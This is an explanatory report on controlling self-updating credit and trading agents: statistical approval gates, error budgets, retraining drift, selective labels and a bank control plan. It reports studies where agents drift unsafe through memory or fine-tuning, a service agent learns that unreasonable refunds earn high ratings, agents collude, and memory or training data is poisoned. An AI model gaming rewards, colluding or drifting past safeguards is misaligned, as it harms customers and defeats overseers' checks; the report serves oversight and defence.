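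Feng and colleagues concluded that their policies could not control errors indefinitely without a large loss of accuracy. They suggested that human experts do a full analysis every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between, much like a change plan that expires. The evidence comes from simulations, and there is little practical experience in medicine to add. According to *AEGIS*, an article on governing medical AI, marketed devices are generally still locked, even though the FDA now accepts change control plans.

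### Comparing with a fixed version

A bank can stop a gradual loss of accuracy the same way it can stop a steady rise in card limits, by testing every candidate against the reference version. The total loss then stays within the margin, barring test errors. Baseline's poor result suggests also testing each candidate against the current version, so that updates don't undo the agent's gains since the reference was fixed.

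China's medical device regulator compares retrained models with a fixed baseline, the last registered version. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, retraining on new data counts as a major change if performance differs significantly from that baseline. This is weaker than a non-inferiority test because even a large loss in performance may not be statistically significant when there are few test cases. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the "major change" label by testing too little. The regulator does not let devices learn during use.

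### Error budgets that shrink

To limit chance errors, the bank can set one error budget α for all its tests and give test number t the share

α(t) = α × 6/(π²t²)

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares never add up to more than α, however many tests follow. With α = 0.05, the first test gets 0.030 and the tenth 0.0003. The thirtieth gets

0.05 × 6/(π² × 900) ≈ 0.000034

or about 1 in 30,000. If all thirty candidates are harmful, the chance that any of them passes is below 5%, compared with about 79% when each faces an ordinary 5% test.

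The smaller share makes it harder for good versions to pass. An ordinary 5% test requires a result 1.645 standard errors above the failure line, and the thirtieth test requires 3.98. Suppose the bank uses enough cases to give a version as good as the old one an 80% chance of passing the ordinary test. With the same number of cases, that version has only a 7% chance at the thirtieth test. To get back to 80%, the bank needs more cases by a factor of

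((3.98 + 0.84) ÷ (1.645 + 0.84))² ≈ 3.8

By the 365th test the factor is 5.6, so most of the slowdown comes early.

For the credit-line agent, even the ordinary test is slow. Each night the agent receives the outcomes of about 2,000 decisions made a year earlier, including about 60 defaults. At an AUC of 0.80, one night's cases give a standard error of about 0.035. If the old and new versions' results have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the difference between their AUCs is about 0.0049. Reducing this to the 0.0004 in the earlier example would take about 150 nights of outcomes, and the thirtieth test would take about 570 nights.

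With a margin of 0.01, the same tests would need about two and six nights. But thirty updates that each lose 0.01 add up to a loss of 0.3, enough to make a good model no better than guessing. The wider margin is therefore safe only if the tests compare each update with a fixed version.

Other ways of dividing the budget leave more for the thirtieth test. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also offers α/[t(t + 1)], which gives that test 0.000054. If the bank knows it will run 365 tests, an equal split gives each one 0.00014.

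Wu and colleagues propose a framework that lets a system modify itself only after a statistical test shows an improvement. In one of their calculations, with at most 512 cases, a modest improvement had a 28.7% chance of passing at the 5% significance level, but only a 4.6% chance at the stricter level set for the tenth test. Even the best possible test would have had only a 14.6% chance of approving it at that stricter level. They also prove that if the evidence from each test is limited in a certain way and the tests' significance levels add up to a finite total, the expected number of approvals is finite, so the system eventually stops approving updates.

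Their simulations give reason to doubt that the strictest budget is worthwhile. With ordinary 5% tests, 3.35% to 3.95% of runs included an approval that brought no improvement, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the shrinking budget. Nearly all the mistaken approvals it prevented were of updates that made no difference, and it also held back useful updates, so the system performed worse overall. A bank might reasonably use a looser budget where a mistaken approval would cause only trivial losses and a strict one where it could cause serious harm.

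### Fresh test data

These calculations assume that the test cases did not influence the candidates. If the bank keeps reusing the same cases and developers or the update procedure have access to the scores, later versions will start to fit those cases in particular.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of reusing test cases. A language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest cover, with up to eight candidates in each of 200 rounds. Choosing the candidate with the highest score on the same 2,000 cases led to 75 false promotions in 30 runs, nearly a fifth of all promotions. Using 10,000 cases reduced the number only to 71.

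Sun and colleagues then told the proposer only which candidate, if any, had passed. Their method, REUSE, also divides the error budget among all the sequences of decisions that could have led to the current test. It made no false promotions and improved accuracy by 7.02 percentage points. Splitting the budget evenly over all possible comparisons also avoided false promotions, but it blocked so many useful changes that accuracy rose by only 2.35 points. Picking the top scorer raised accuracy by 7.04 points despite its errors, because the real improvements far outweighed them. Nightly updates to a mature credit model would probably bring smaller gains, so errors would matter more.

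REUSE suits systems that accept changes rarely. Suppose the credit-line agent has one candidate a night and the gate has approved 20 of the first 29. The thirtieth test's share is then at most

0.05 ÷ (30 × 31 × 21 × 22 × 10,015,005) ≈ 10⁻¹⁴

where the last number counts the ways to choose 20 nights out of 29. No realistic nightly update could pass at that level.

Testing each update on new data avoids this penalty. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes a validator that freezes each candidate, simulates new data and then tests the candidate, using a budget that shrinks with 1/t². One system in the paper decides whether two drug products deliver the same amount of active substance. Over 20 runs of ten updates each, unchecked updating let the rate of false claims rise as high as 9.8%, against a target of 5%. Tests on a fixed benchmark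 approved a version above 5% in a fifth of the runs. With new simulated data, no released version exceeded 4.5%, and the final versions kept 82% of the power achieved by always choosing the best valid update.

In a second example, on product launches, the fixed benchmark worked well because it happened to cover the conditions in which updates did harm. Similarly, the guarantee from simulated data covers only the conditions that Sun and colleagues simulate. A bank can simulate customers, but it must rely on a model of how a higher limit affects their defaults, and that model may be wrong.

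### Running the new version beside the old one

A bank can also collect new test data by running a frozen candidate in parallel with the current version. Once the outcomes are known, it counts the cases that only the candidate got right and those that only the current version got right. Cases where both were right or both were wrong don't help determine which is better.

Wu and colleagues used this comparison on stored images. In 25,000 draws, a retrained image classifier was right when its predecessor was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate approved the retrained version. For the next candidate, the counts were 401 and 405, and the gate kept the existing version.

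Staff will want to look at the results before the parallel run ends. If they check every day and stop at the first pass, the error rate of an ordinary 5% test rises above 5%. Sun and colleagues report that daily checking raised the rate of false launches to 17% in the product-launch example.

Tests that are valid at any stopping time solve this problem. One kind works like a series of bets. The bank starts with an imaginary $1 and, whenever exactly one of the two versions gets a case right, bets a quarter of its money on the new one. A win multiplies the money by 1.25 and a loss by 0.75. If the new version is no better, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The bank can check after every case and approve the version once the money reaches $20. At the thirtieth test under the shrinking budget, the money would have to reach about $30,000,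 which takes about 3.4 times as many cases at the same growth rate. Adding the margin to each result turns this into a non-inferiority test.

Sengupta, who works at JPMorgan Chase, designed an agent around such tests in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026). The underlying language model stays frozen, and changes to the agent's instructions and tools must pass a gate with a fixed error budget. The gate can hold a change back indefinitely if the evidence never suffices. But the live coding experiments left out this gate because it took too long to run, so they do not show how well it works.

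Parallel runs also conflict with frequent updates. If a fraud detector retrains nightly and its outcomes take 30 days to arrive, the bank has to run about 30 candidates at once, and each is a month old before it can be used. The credit-line agent's outcomes take a year, so the bank would have to run about 365 candidates, each a year old when approved. The bank could instead test tonight's candidate on year-old decisions whose outcomes have just arrived. This would be faster, but it would measure how the candidate would have performed on last year's customers.

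### When the future differs from the test data

An error budget limits the risk that a bad version passes by luck. It gives no protection when a version really was better on the test data but the relation between inputs and outcomes later changes. Wu and colleagues note that giving each period its own budget does not solve this problem either.

The bio-creep simulations by Feng and colleagues show that a guarantee can fail badly. In one simulation, the candidate updates were worse than the approved version on average but better at certain times. BAC approved some of them at those times and ended with a specificity of 0.632, compared with 0.772 for the version that never changed. BAC still controlled its errors when conditions changed but the ranking of the versions did not.

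A gate can also reject an update the bank needs. If layoffs have made heavy card users riskier, a candidate that has learned this from missed payments may do worse on last year's outcomes than the outdated version, and the gate would then reject it.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) replaces the assumption of a constant population with a limit on how much any model's average error can change between one period and the recent past. Its method learns from experience how readily to approve updates, and it can decline to make a prediction for a fixed penalty. It guarantees that average error, including these penalties, stays below the penalty for declining plus a small margin. A bank could decline by sending the case to a credit officer, but if that is expensive, the penalty is high and the guarantee allows a lot of error.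 A sudden wave of layoffs might also change a model's error by more than the assumed limit.

Another approach requires no assumption about how the data change. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, keep the original model and learn a small correction to its score after each outcome. The correction starts close to zero and grows only as evidence accumulates. They prove that, over the whole period, the average prediction error cannot exceed the original model's by more than a chosen margin, even if someone picks the data to make the method perform badly. The guarantee applies to the update procedure, so it doesn't depend on a gate approving each version.

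They tested the method by predicting a chronic lung disease in 108,002 hospital admissions from 2012 to 2020. The original model had an average AUC of 0.904. Combining it with a regularly refitted model raised the average to 0.925. The refitted model alone reached 0.924, but its probabilities were less accurate and it came with no guarantee.

The method needs accurate outcomes, and in its basic form it receives each one before making the next prediction, but the credit-line agent has to wait a year for each outcome. The guarantee also becomes weaker as the correction uses more variables. Feng and colleagues warn that, because the guarantee covers only the average, the updated model can be worse than the original for a time or for a particular group of patients. To protect each group, they would have to run a separate correction for each, with far fewer outcomes to learn from.

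## Does retraining preserve the behaviour that was tested?

A new version of an agent can pass an accuracy test and still behave differently from the version that reviewers examined. Approval gates mostly compare averages, which can stay the same even if the agent drops a safeguard, reverses its decisions on thousands of customers or stops lending to people who would have repaid.

Retraining can change the tested behaviour for two main reasons. Learning from new data can overwrite what the agent learned earlier. The agent's decisions also determine which outcomes it sees, so a mistake can keep the agent from seeing the evidence that would correct it.

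### How new data can erase old behaviour

A model stores everything it has learned in one set of weights. Training on new data changes those weights to reduce errors on that data, but ordinary training does nothing to protect behaviour that the new data don't exercise. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier behaviour catastrophic forgetting.

A simple model might start from a 2% default risk, add 8 points for customers who are late with a payment and subtract 5 points for seasonal workers, who tend to catch up. It gives a late seasonal worker a 5% risk, which is correct. Over the summer no seasonal workers are late, but other late customers start to default at 14%, so retraining raises the late-payment weight from 8 points to 12. The next winter the model gives a late seasonal worker a 9% risk, although nothing about seasonal workers has changed.

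A language model can lose a safeguard when it is retrained. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, as the old task, and fine-tuning (further training on a user's own data) as the new one. According to *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), Qi and colleagues had shown by 2024 that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken safety training.

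A retraining agent goes through many such rounds. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two small language models on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They tried all six orders and measured the share of harmful requests that each model carried out. On average, that share rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B, and it ended higher than it started in every order.

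After training on the same three datasets, Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% with the best order to 52.1% with the worst. A bank that approves an update procedure therefore can't predict the resulting behaviour just from knowing which data will arrive. The size of the effect also depends on the model, since a third one, Gemma-2-9B, went only from 2.1% to 8.5%.

### Equal accuracy, different decisions

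Even if an update erases nothing important, it can change which applicants get credit. Predictive churn is the share of cases on which the old and new versions disagree. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is 90% accurate and a successor that is 91% accurate. At best, the new model keeps every correct answer and fixes one more case in a hundred, so churn is 1%. At worst, it corrects all the old model's errors (10% of cases) but makes its own errors (9%) on cases the old one got right, so churn is 19%.

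On 400,000 accounts, one update would change 4,000 decisions and the other 76,000, but a check based only on accuracy would not distinguish between them. With nightly updates, a customer near the cut-off could gain a higher limit one day and lose it the next.

Some churn is welcome because a changed decision may correct an earlier error. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) warns that forcing a new model to match the old one's predictions too closely stops it learning from new data. But an update can also make correct decisions wrong, and for language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single warning sign predicts these errors in every setting.

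The underlying problem is that many models can fit the same data about equally well. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) named it predictive multiplicity. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose measuring it for each person. The developer trains many models of similar accuracy and counts how many decide the person's case each way. The conflict ratio is

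c = min(n₁, n₀) ÷ (n₁ + n₀)

where n₁ is the number of models that say yes and n₀ the number that say no. If 60 of 100 models would raise a customer's limit and 40 would not, the ratio is 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. The decision then depends largely on which model the bank happened to install. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act's rules on reporting accuracy for specific persons give providers a reason to disclose this, and they want people involved in deciding high-conflict cases.

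Training the extra models takes computing time, though in one of their artificial tests 200 models gave a good approximation. A bank that retrains every night could start by comparing the past versions it already has. This would take little extra computing, but their disagreement would reflect real changes in the data as well as multiplicity.

The problem may be smaller than the theoretical worst case. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that similarly accurate models of reoffending agreed on individuals much more often than the worst case would suggest. A bank can't tell whether the same is true of its own models without measuring, so it should count the decisions that change after each update, including those that reverse within a few weeks.

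### Experiments on agents that keep learning

Since 2025, researchers have tested language-model agents that learn from their own work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025) compared agents' safety before and after they updated their weights, memory, tools or workflow. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, 2026) let seven models collect notes from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful tasks. Han, Xiong and colleagues (*Alignment Tipping Process*, 2025) trained a model to use a calculation tool where appropriate and then gave it easy problems that did not need one.

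| Study and agent | What the agent learned from | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B | Three rounds of coding tasks, summarised in memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues, coding workflow on Qwen2.5-72B | 20 rounds of automatic changes to the workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
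| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Notes on harmless web tasks | Harmful web tasks carried out | 37% | 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Notes on harmless web tasks | Harmful web tasks carried out | 17% | 23% |
| Han and colleagues, Qwen3-4B with extra training | Five rounds of easy maths problems | Hard problems on which it used the tool | 57.3% | 17.2% |

In the memory and notes experiments, all of this happened without any change to the model's weights.

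All seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested became less safe on all three benchmarks. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, they replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful web tasks, about the same as before it had any notes. They think the notes did harm by explaining how to complete tasks but never when to decline them. By analogy, a credit-line agent that records which limit increases went well might collect many reasons to act and few reasons to leave an account alone.

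The maths experiment has a closer parallel in banking. Each use of the tool counted against the agent, and on easy problems the tool didn't help. The agent learned to use it less and did the same on hard problems, where its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The original model, without the extra training in tool use, fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%, so that training didn't protect the agent. An agent that learns from thousands of routine accounts that a fresh credit report is rarely worth the fee may likewise stop ordering reports on risky accounts.

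Behaviour can change gradually or suddenly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions with no detectable anomaly at any single step. But in one of Shao and colleagues' simulations, a customer service agent behaved safely for about 60 rounds and then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A monthly test could miss such a change for weeks.

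The agents in these studies ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers designed the tests to provoke failures. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's past successes pointed towards the wrong action. Seven leading models took a harmful action in 71.8% of these cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. Memory therefore caused the failures, but the result does not measure how often a deployed agent would meet such a case. A credit model that only produces numbers also has no refusal behaviour to lose, so the results apply most directly to agents that combine such a model with a language model, notes and tools.

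### Outcomes the agent never sees

A lender learns whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan, so it has no repayment data on the people it refuses. This gap, known as the selective labels problem, can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, an online lender, covering 53,367 loans and 337,277 refusals. LendingClub made no loans to people with credit scores below 660, who made at least 46% of the applications.

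Retraining can turn a temporary mistake into a permanent one. Suppose, for simplicity, that the credit-line agent sets limits once a year and cuts a customer's limit from $5,000 to $500 if it estimates the risk of default at above 5%. In a region with 10,000 customers, a factory closes for a year. Of the 9,000 newer customers, 6% default, compared with 1% of the 1,000 longest-standing customers. The agent cuts the newer customers' limits and leaves the others unchanged.

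The factory then reopens. Only 3% of the newer customers would now default at a $5,000 limit, but none of them has that limit any more. The region used to supply 10,000 outcomes a year at $5,000, and now it supplies 1,000, all from long-standing customers. The agent can't learn about the newer customers from those outcomes, so its estimate of their default rate stays at 6% and it never restores their limits.

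If the agent had made the opposite mistake and put their risk at 1% when it was really 3%, it would have kept lending, seen three times as many defaults as it expected and raised its estimate. An agent that overestimates risk and lends too little doesn't get the repayment data that would show its mistake.

Small groups can fall into this trap by chance. In a group of 200 customers with a true default rate of 3%, there is about an 8% chance that at least ten of them default in a given year, which is a rate of 5% or more. If the agent cuts a group's limits whenever that happens, the chance that it has done so within ten years is

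1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

and the group has no way back. More frequent updates give it more chances to be unlucky.

An approval gate will not detect this, because its test cases come from accounts with known outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that evaluating credit algorithms only on approved applicants systematically misrepresents their accuracy and fairness across all applicants. A common remedy is "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as filling in the missing outcomes, for example by extrapolating from approved customers. For LendingClub applicants with scores below 660, that would mean extrapolating to people unlike anyone who got a loan.

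Differences between decision-makers can also help, because lenient loan officers approve some customers whom stricter ones would refuse, and the bank can then see how those customers behave. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops methods based on this idea. A bank that replaces 50 loan officers with one agent loses most of that variation.

### Predictions that change what they predict

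So far the agent's decisions have not affected the customers' true risk, but they may. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that judges an applicant risky and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

In their notation, θ stands for the model's parameters, and D(θ) is the mix of customers and outcomes that results when the bank acts on that model. Each retraining finds the parameters that fit the data produced under the previous version. The process settles if it reaches a stable point, a model that retraining on its own results would leave unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens if

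ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by some amount, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times that amount.
- β measures how smooth the loss is, the loss being the penalty for prediction errors that training tries to reduce. The slope of the loss changes by at most β times any change in the data or the parameters.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A large γ means that the data pin down the best parameters firmly.

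If the model changes by Δ, the data shift by at most εΔ. That changes the slope of the loss by at most βεΔ, which shifts the best-fitting parameters by at most βεΔ/γ. So when βε/γ is below 1, each retraining changes the model by less than the one before.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which is the predicted default rate for one group, and the loss is ½(y − θ)², where y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. Then β and γ both equal 1, so the condition is ε < 1. Suppose also that limit cuts leave some customers short of cash, so the true rate is 2% + 0.5θ. A prediction of 2% then leads to a true rate of 3%. Retraining raises the prediction to 3%, then 3.5%, then 3.75%, and it settles at 4%.

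If the true rate were 2% + 1.2θ, the predictions would be 2%, 4.4%, 7.3% and 10.7%, and would keep rising. Cutting limits might instead reduce defaults, because customers would have less to repay. If the true rate were 8% − 1.2θ, a prediction of 3% would be followed by 4.4%, 2.7%, 4.7% and 2.3%. The agent would alternately cut and raise limits, by a little more each time.

A stable point can still be bad for customers. At 4%, the model in the first case predicts exactly what happens and would pass a back-test, but the bank's own response to the prediction causes half of the defaults. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under similar conditions, a stable model is close to the model with the lowest possible prediction error. However, prediction error does not measure the harm of a default that the bank helped to cause.

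The theorem is more useful as a design guide than as a test. It assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which would not hold in a recession. It also assumes a loss that curves upwards everywhere, which many machine learning models don't have. A bank would struggle to measure ε, but the bank can lower it by letting the agent make only small changes to limits, and can raise γ by adding a penalty for large weights. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that, under further assumptions and with roughly half the sensitivity the theorem allows, a developer can minimise the error directly, taking into account the model's own influence on the data.

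Nightly retraining would not make the credit-line agent settle much faster, because customers take a year to respond fully to a limit. In the 4% example, the gap halves with each cycle, so shrinking it by a factor of about 1,000 would take ten cycles, or roughly ten years.

Customers may also change their behaviour to get a better score, as the Kenyan borrowers did when they moved more money through their accounts. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case and simulate it with credit data, letting applicants adjust features such as their number of open credit lines.

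### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

The data an agent learns from may also depend on other agents. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several traders have private information about an asset's value. According to Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, the traders use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in an endlessly repeated version of a standard trading model from 1985.

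Each algorithm learns only to maximise its own present and future profit. A trader who buys heavily on good news pushes the price up and reveals the news to everyone, so all the traders earn more if they all hold back. The algorithms learned to hold back and kept earning more than competitive profits, without any agreement, communication or intent. Competition should have prevented this, since each could gain by trading a little more than the rest.

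Dou and colleagues found two ways this happens. In the first, the algorithms trade gently until the price suggests that someone has traded too much, and then trade aggressively for a while, which punishes the deviation. This arises when random trading causes little noise and many other investors pay little attention to information. The second arises under other conditions and comes from a flaw in learning. An algorithm that tries aggressive trading and has bad luck rarely tries it again, so it never finds out that the strategy was profitable on average. If all the algorithms share this flaw, they all end up trading gently. The credit-line agent that stops lending to a region has much the same problem.

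Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement and wrongdoing, while the paper he criticises rules out agreement and intent. He has a point about the word, and a court might well agree with him. The label matters less to a supervisor concerned with how well markets work, since Dou and colleagues found that prices can become less informative and trading more difficult. Their evidence comes from simulations, which is a stronger reason for caution.

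Checks on a single model would miss the problem. A validator would normally test a trading algorithm on recorded prices, which do not react to its trades. The algorithm would look profitable, stay within its position limits and contain no instruction to cooperate with anyone, and its restraint would look like prudence. The pattern appears only when several algorithms learn together, so a validator would have to run copies of the algorithm in a simulated market, compare their joint profits with the competitive level, and force one copy to trade more to see whether the others retaliate. A bank can do this with its own algorithms but not with its rivals', so only a supervisor or an exchange could test the real combination.

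The effect of training each agent separately not to collude may not last. Han and colleagues had eight language-model agents repeatedly choose whether to collude, with a reward if at least four did. Before any safety training, 76.8% of the choices were collusive. The better of two training methods cut this to 35.7%, but the rate climbed again over three rounds as agents saw others succeed. When the reward required six or eight colluders, early failures deterred the agents from colluding.

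### Countermeasures and their costs

The most direct protection is to run a fixed set of behavioural tests after every update. Because these tests check what the agent does, reviewers can run them without waiting for outcomes. They might require that another missed payment never lowers a customer's estimated risk, that two customers who differ only in their address get the same limit, and that the agent still sends large increases to a credit officer. The set has to be large to catch rare failures. If an update makes the agent misbehave in 1% of situations, there is still about a 5% chance that 300 random test cases will all miss it (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

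Fixed tests also cover only what their designers thought of. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. After either of two updates, the agent reaches the destination with the same score and number of steps, but after one of them it knocks the sushi aside. No check based on score and steps can distinguish the two updates. The paper's method searches for an alternative update that gets the same score as the proposed one but behaves differently, runs both from the same saved state, and asks a language model whether the proposed one is riskier.

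Over ten generations of updates in simple grid worlds, the method reduced the share of runs in which the agent got worse at some point from 30.39% to 0.43%. It was less reliable for written notes in customer service, where a random harmful update looked riskier than a random harmless one 83% of the time, up from 68%. Each update takes about one extra run for every alternative in every situation, so 20 alternatives in 50 situations take about 1,000 extra runs.

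To reduce forgetting, developers can mix old data into each round of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 stored examples of good behaviour to every 5,000 new ones. Mistral then carried out only 1.0% of harmful requests, but it also refused 66.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 13.0% originally. Its scores on the three new tasks hardly changed, so a test of task performance would not have detected the extra refusals. Training the model to stay close to its original outputs on the stored examples, instead of copying the ideal answers, limited these refusals to 18.1%. But this method also preserved the original model's faults, and Mistral still carried out 46.7% of harmful requests.

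Mixing old data into retraining makes a credit model slower to learn. After real concept drift, last year's cases reflect a relation between inputs and outcomes that no longer holds, and training on them makes the model keep more of that relation. The bank could instead keep old cases only for behaviour that should never change, such as the response to a missed payment.

Limited random exploration addresses selective labels. In the factory example, the bank could pick 1,000 of the 9,000 newer customers at random and leave their limits at $5,000 whatever the agent recommends. A year later it would expect 30 defaults, and the standard error of the measured rate would be

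√(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

That is precise enough to show that the risk is probably below 5%, so the agent could restore the other 8,000 limits. If the risk had stayed at 6%, about 60 of the 1,000 would have defaulted, and the higher limits would have cost the bank up to 60 × $4,500 = $270,000. The same data would show how defaults respond to limits, which the bank needs to know to estimate ε.

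Besides costing the bank money, exploration gives some people credit they cannot repay and treats similar customers differently at random. The bank can reduce the harm by excluding customers already in obvious difficulty, but then it learns nothing about them. Exploration also takes as long as the label delay, and a small group may have too few customers to give a clear answer.

The bank has to screen retraining data for manipulation, because anyone who can influence the data can influence the next version of the agent. Suppose 500 genuine customers share a pattern of card use and 30 of them, or 6%, default. A fraud ring opens 1,500 accounts with the same pattern and repays everything for a year. The default rate for the pattern falls to 30 ÷ 2,000, or 1.5%, and the retrained agent raises credit limits for everyone who fits it. The ring then draws the full amount on all its accounts and disappears.

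Checking records one by one would not stop this, since each of the ring's accounts did repay. The bank could limit how much weight recently opened accounts carry, or have someone examine any batch that sharply shifts the estimate for one group before the agent retrains on it. But a real change looks much the same, so a rule strict enough to stop the fraud ring might also hold back the first signs of a wave of layoffs, or filter out honest customers with unusual habits.

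Notes and tools need screening too. Duan and colleagues cite an attack that plants malicious records in an agent's memory through ordinary conversations. When Shao and colleagues offered agents software from the internet with hidden malicious code, the best model refused only 7.28% of it. Even when explicitly told to check for danger, it refused only 69.0%. A bank would be safer letting the agent use only tools that staff have approved, although the agent would then have to wait for approval before using anything new.

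## The requirements applied to a credit-line agent

A bank could apply the model risk guidance to the credit-line agent one requirement at a time. The second column of the table draws on the 2011 guidance and the Federal Reserve's 2026 text. Every entry in the last two columns is an inference by analogy, because the agencies excluded agentic AI from SR 26-2.

| Requirement | For an ordinary model | Nearest equivalent for the agent | Does it carry over? |
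|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Development starts from a clear purpose (2026) | The same, plus a list of permitted actions | Unchanged |
| Inventory entry | Enough information to understand the risks (2026) | One entry for the agent and its change plan, linked to an automatic log of versions | Altered |
| Conceptual soundness | Validators assess design, assumptions and data (both) | They assess the update procedure and the agent's effect on its own data | Altered |
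| Testing before use | Validation generally comes before first use (2026) | A replay for the procedure and an approval gate for each version | Altered |
| Outcomes analysis | The bank compares outputs with what happened (both) | It does so for the procedure, a year late | Fails for single versions |
| Ongoing monitoring | The bank checks performance as conditions change (both) | It watches early signals and compares each version with the reference version | Altered |
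| Limits on use | The bank restricts uses in which the model is unreliable (2011) | Separate software caps the agent's actions | Altered |
| Effective challenge | Skilled, independent people can get the model changed (both) | They challenge the change plan and a sample of versions | Altered; fails for each nightly version |
| Documentation | Records support continuity and track exceptions (2026) | Software records every version and decision | Altered |
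| Internal audit | Auditors check that staff follow the procedures for updating models (2011) | The same | Unchanged |

### What the analogies leave out

The requirement to state a model's purpose is easy to apply to an agent, but the agent can drift away from that purpose. The agencies suggest extra analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use, which assumes that somebody decides to extend it. Suppose the bank built the agent to reduce default losses, and its training also rewards interest income. After some months, it may be raising limits mainly for customers who carry large balances. Nobody would order the extra analysis, because this new use wasn't anyone's decision. A credit officer would have to compare the agent's actions with its stated purpose every few months. Under the OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster summarises it, a bank may also document what an agent is not supposed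 to do, which would make the comparison easier.

The inventory entry should list every other system that uses the agent's estimates. The 2026 text treats dependencies between models as a source of aggregate risk. If the bank's forecast of loan losses uses the agent's default estimates, a nightly update to the agent also changes the forecast, without approval from the forecast's validators. The bank could avoid this by using the reference version's estimates in the forecast.

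Each nightly version would go into use a year before its outcomes are known, so every version would need the guidance's exception for models used before validation is complete. The safeguards that the agencies describe for special circumstances would therefore have to be permanent.

Outcomes analysis is the hardest requirement to replace. Google's *Applying model risk management guidance to artificial intelligence/machine learning-based risk models* (2023) argues that banks should rely mainly on extensive outcomes testing for models that change, and that explanations may be less useful for showing that a model is sound. Google sells such models, so it benefits if banks ask for fewer explanations. The argument is reasonable for the paper's subject, fraud and money laundering models, but the paper leaves out consumer credit underwriting because it raises separate legal issues. The outcomes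 of a credit-line agent's decisions are not known in time, and the bank cannot do without explanations because the law gives customers a right to reasons.

### An example control plan

The following plan is for a bank with $5 billion of capital. All its numbers are illustrative, and a bank would adjust them after testing.

The plan starts from the 13 months that the bank may need to detect drift. It allows 500 limit increases a day of at most $1,000 each, and at most one a week per account. Over 56 weeks, the agent can add at most

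56 × 7 × 500 × $1,000 = $196 million

If a fifth of that defaulted and the bank recovered nothing, it would lose $39 million, or 0.8% of its capital.

The bank freezes the list of inputs, the model's architecture, the training code and its settings, the approval gate and the caps. It also freezes the language model that reads customers' messages, along with the agent's instructions and notes. Before raising a customer's limit, card issuers are legally required to consider whether the customer can afford the minimum payments, so a fixed rule outside the agent checks this.

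Only the default model's weights may change each night, and only within a set range. On 10,000 test profiles, the average credit limit must stay within $300 of the reference version's. For each of 20 customer groups, the estimated default risk must not fall more than a quarter below the reference version's estimate. The plan doesn't limit increases in estimated risk, because the bank may need to react quickly to bad news. That makes it easier for the agent to overestimate a group's risk and stop lending to it, so 4,000 randomly chosen accounts follow a fixed rule and keep supplying outcomes.

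The gate compares each candidate with the reference version on the latest 30 nights of outcomes, which the candidate has not trained on. The permitted loss of AUC is 0.01. The bank divides a 5% error budget equally among 365 tests. If the two versions' results have a 0.95 correlation, a candidate as good as the reference version passes about 90% of the time.

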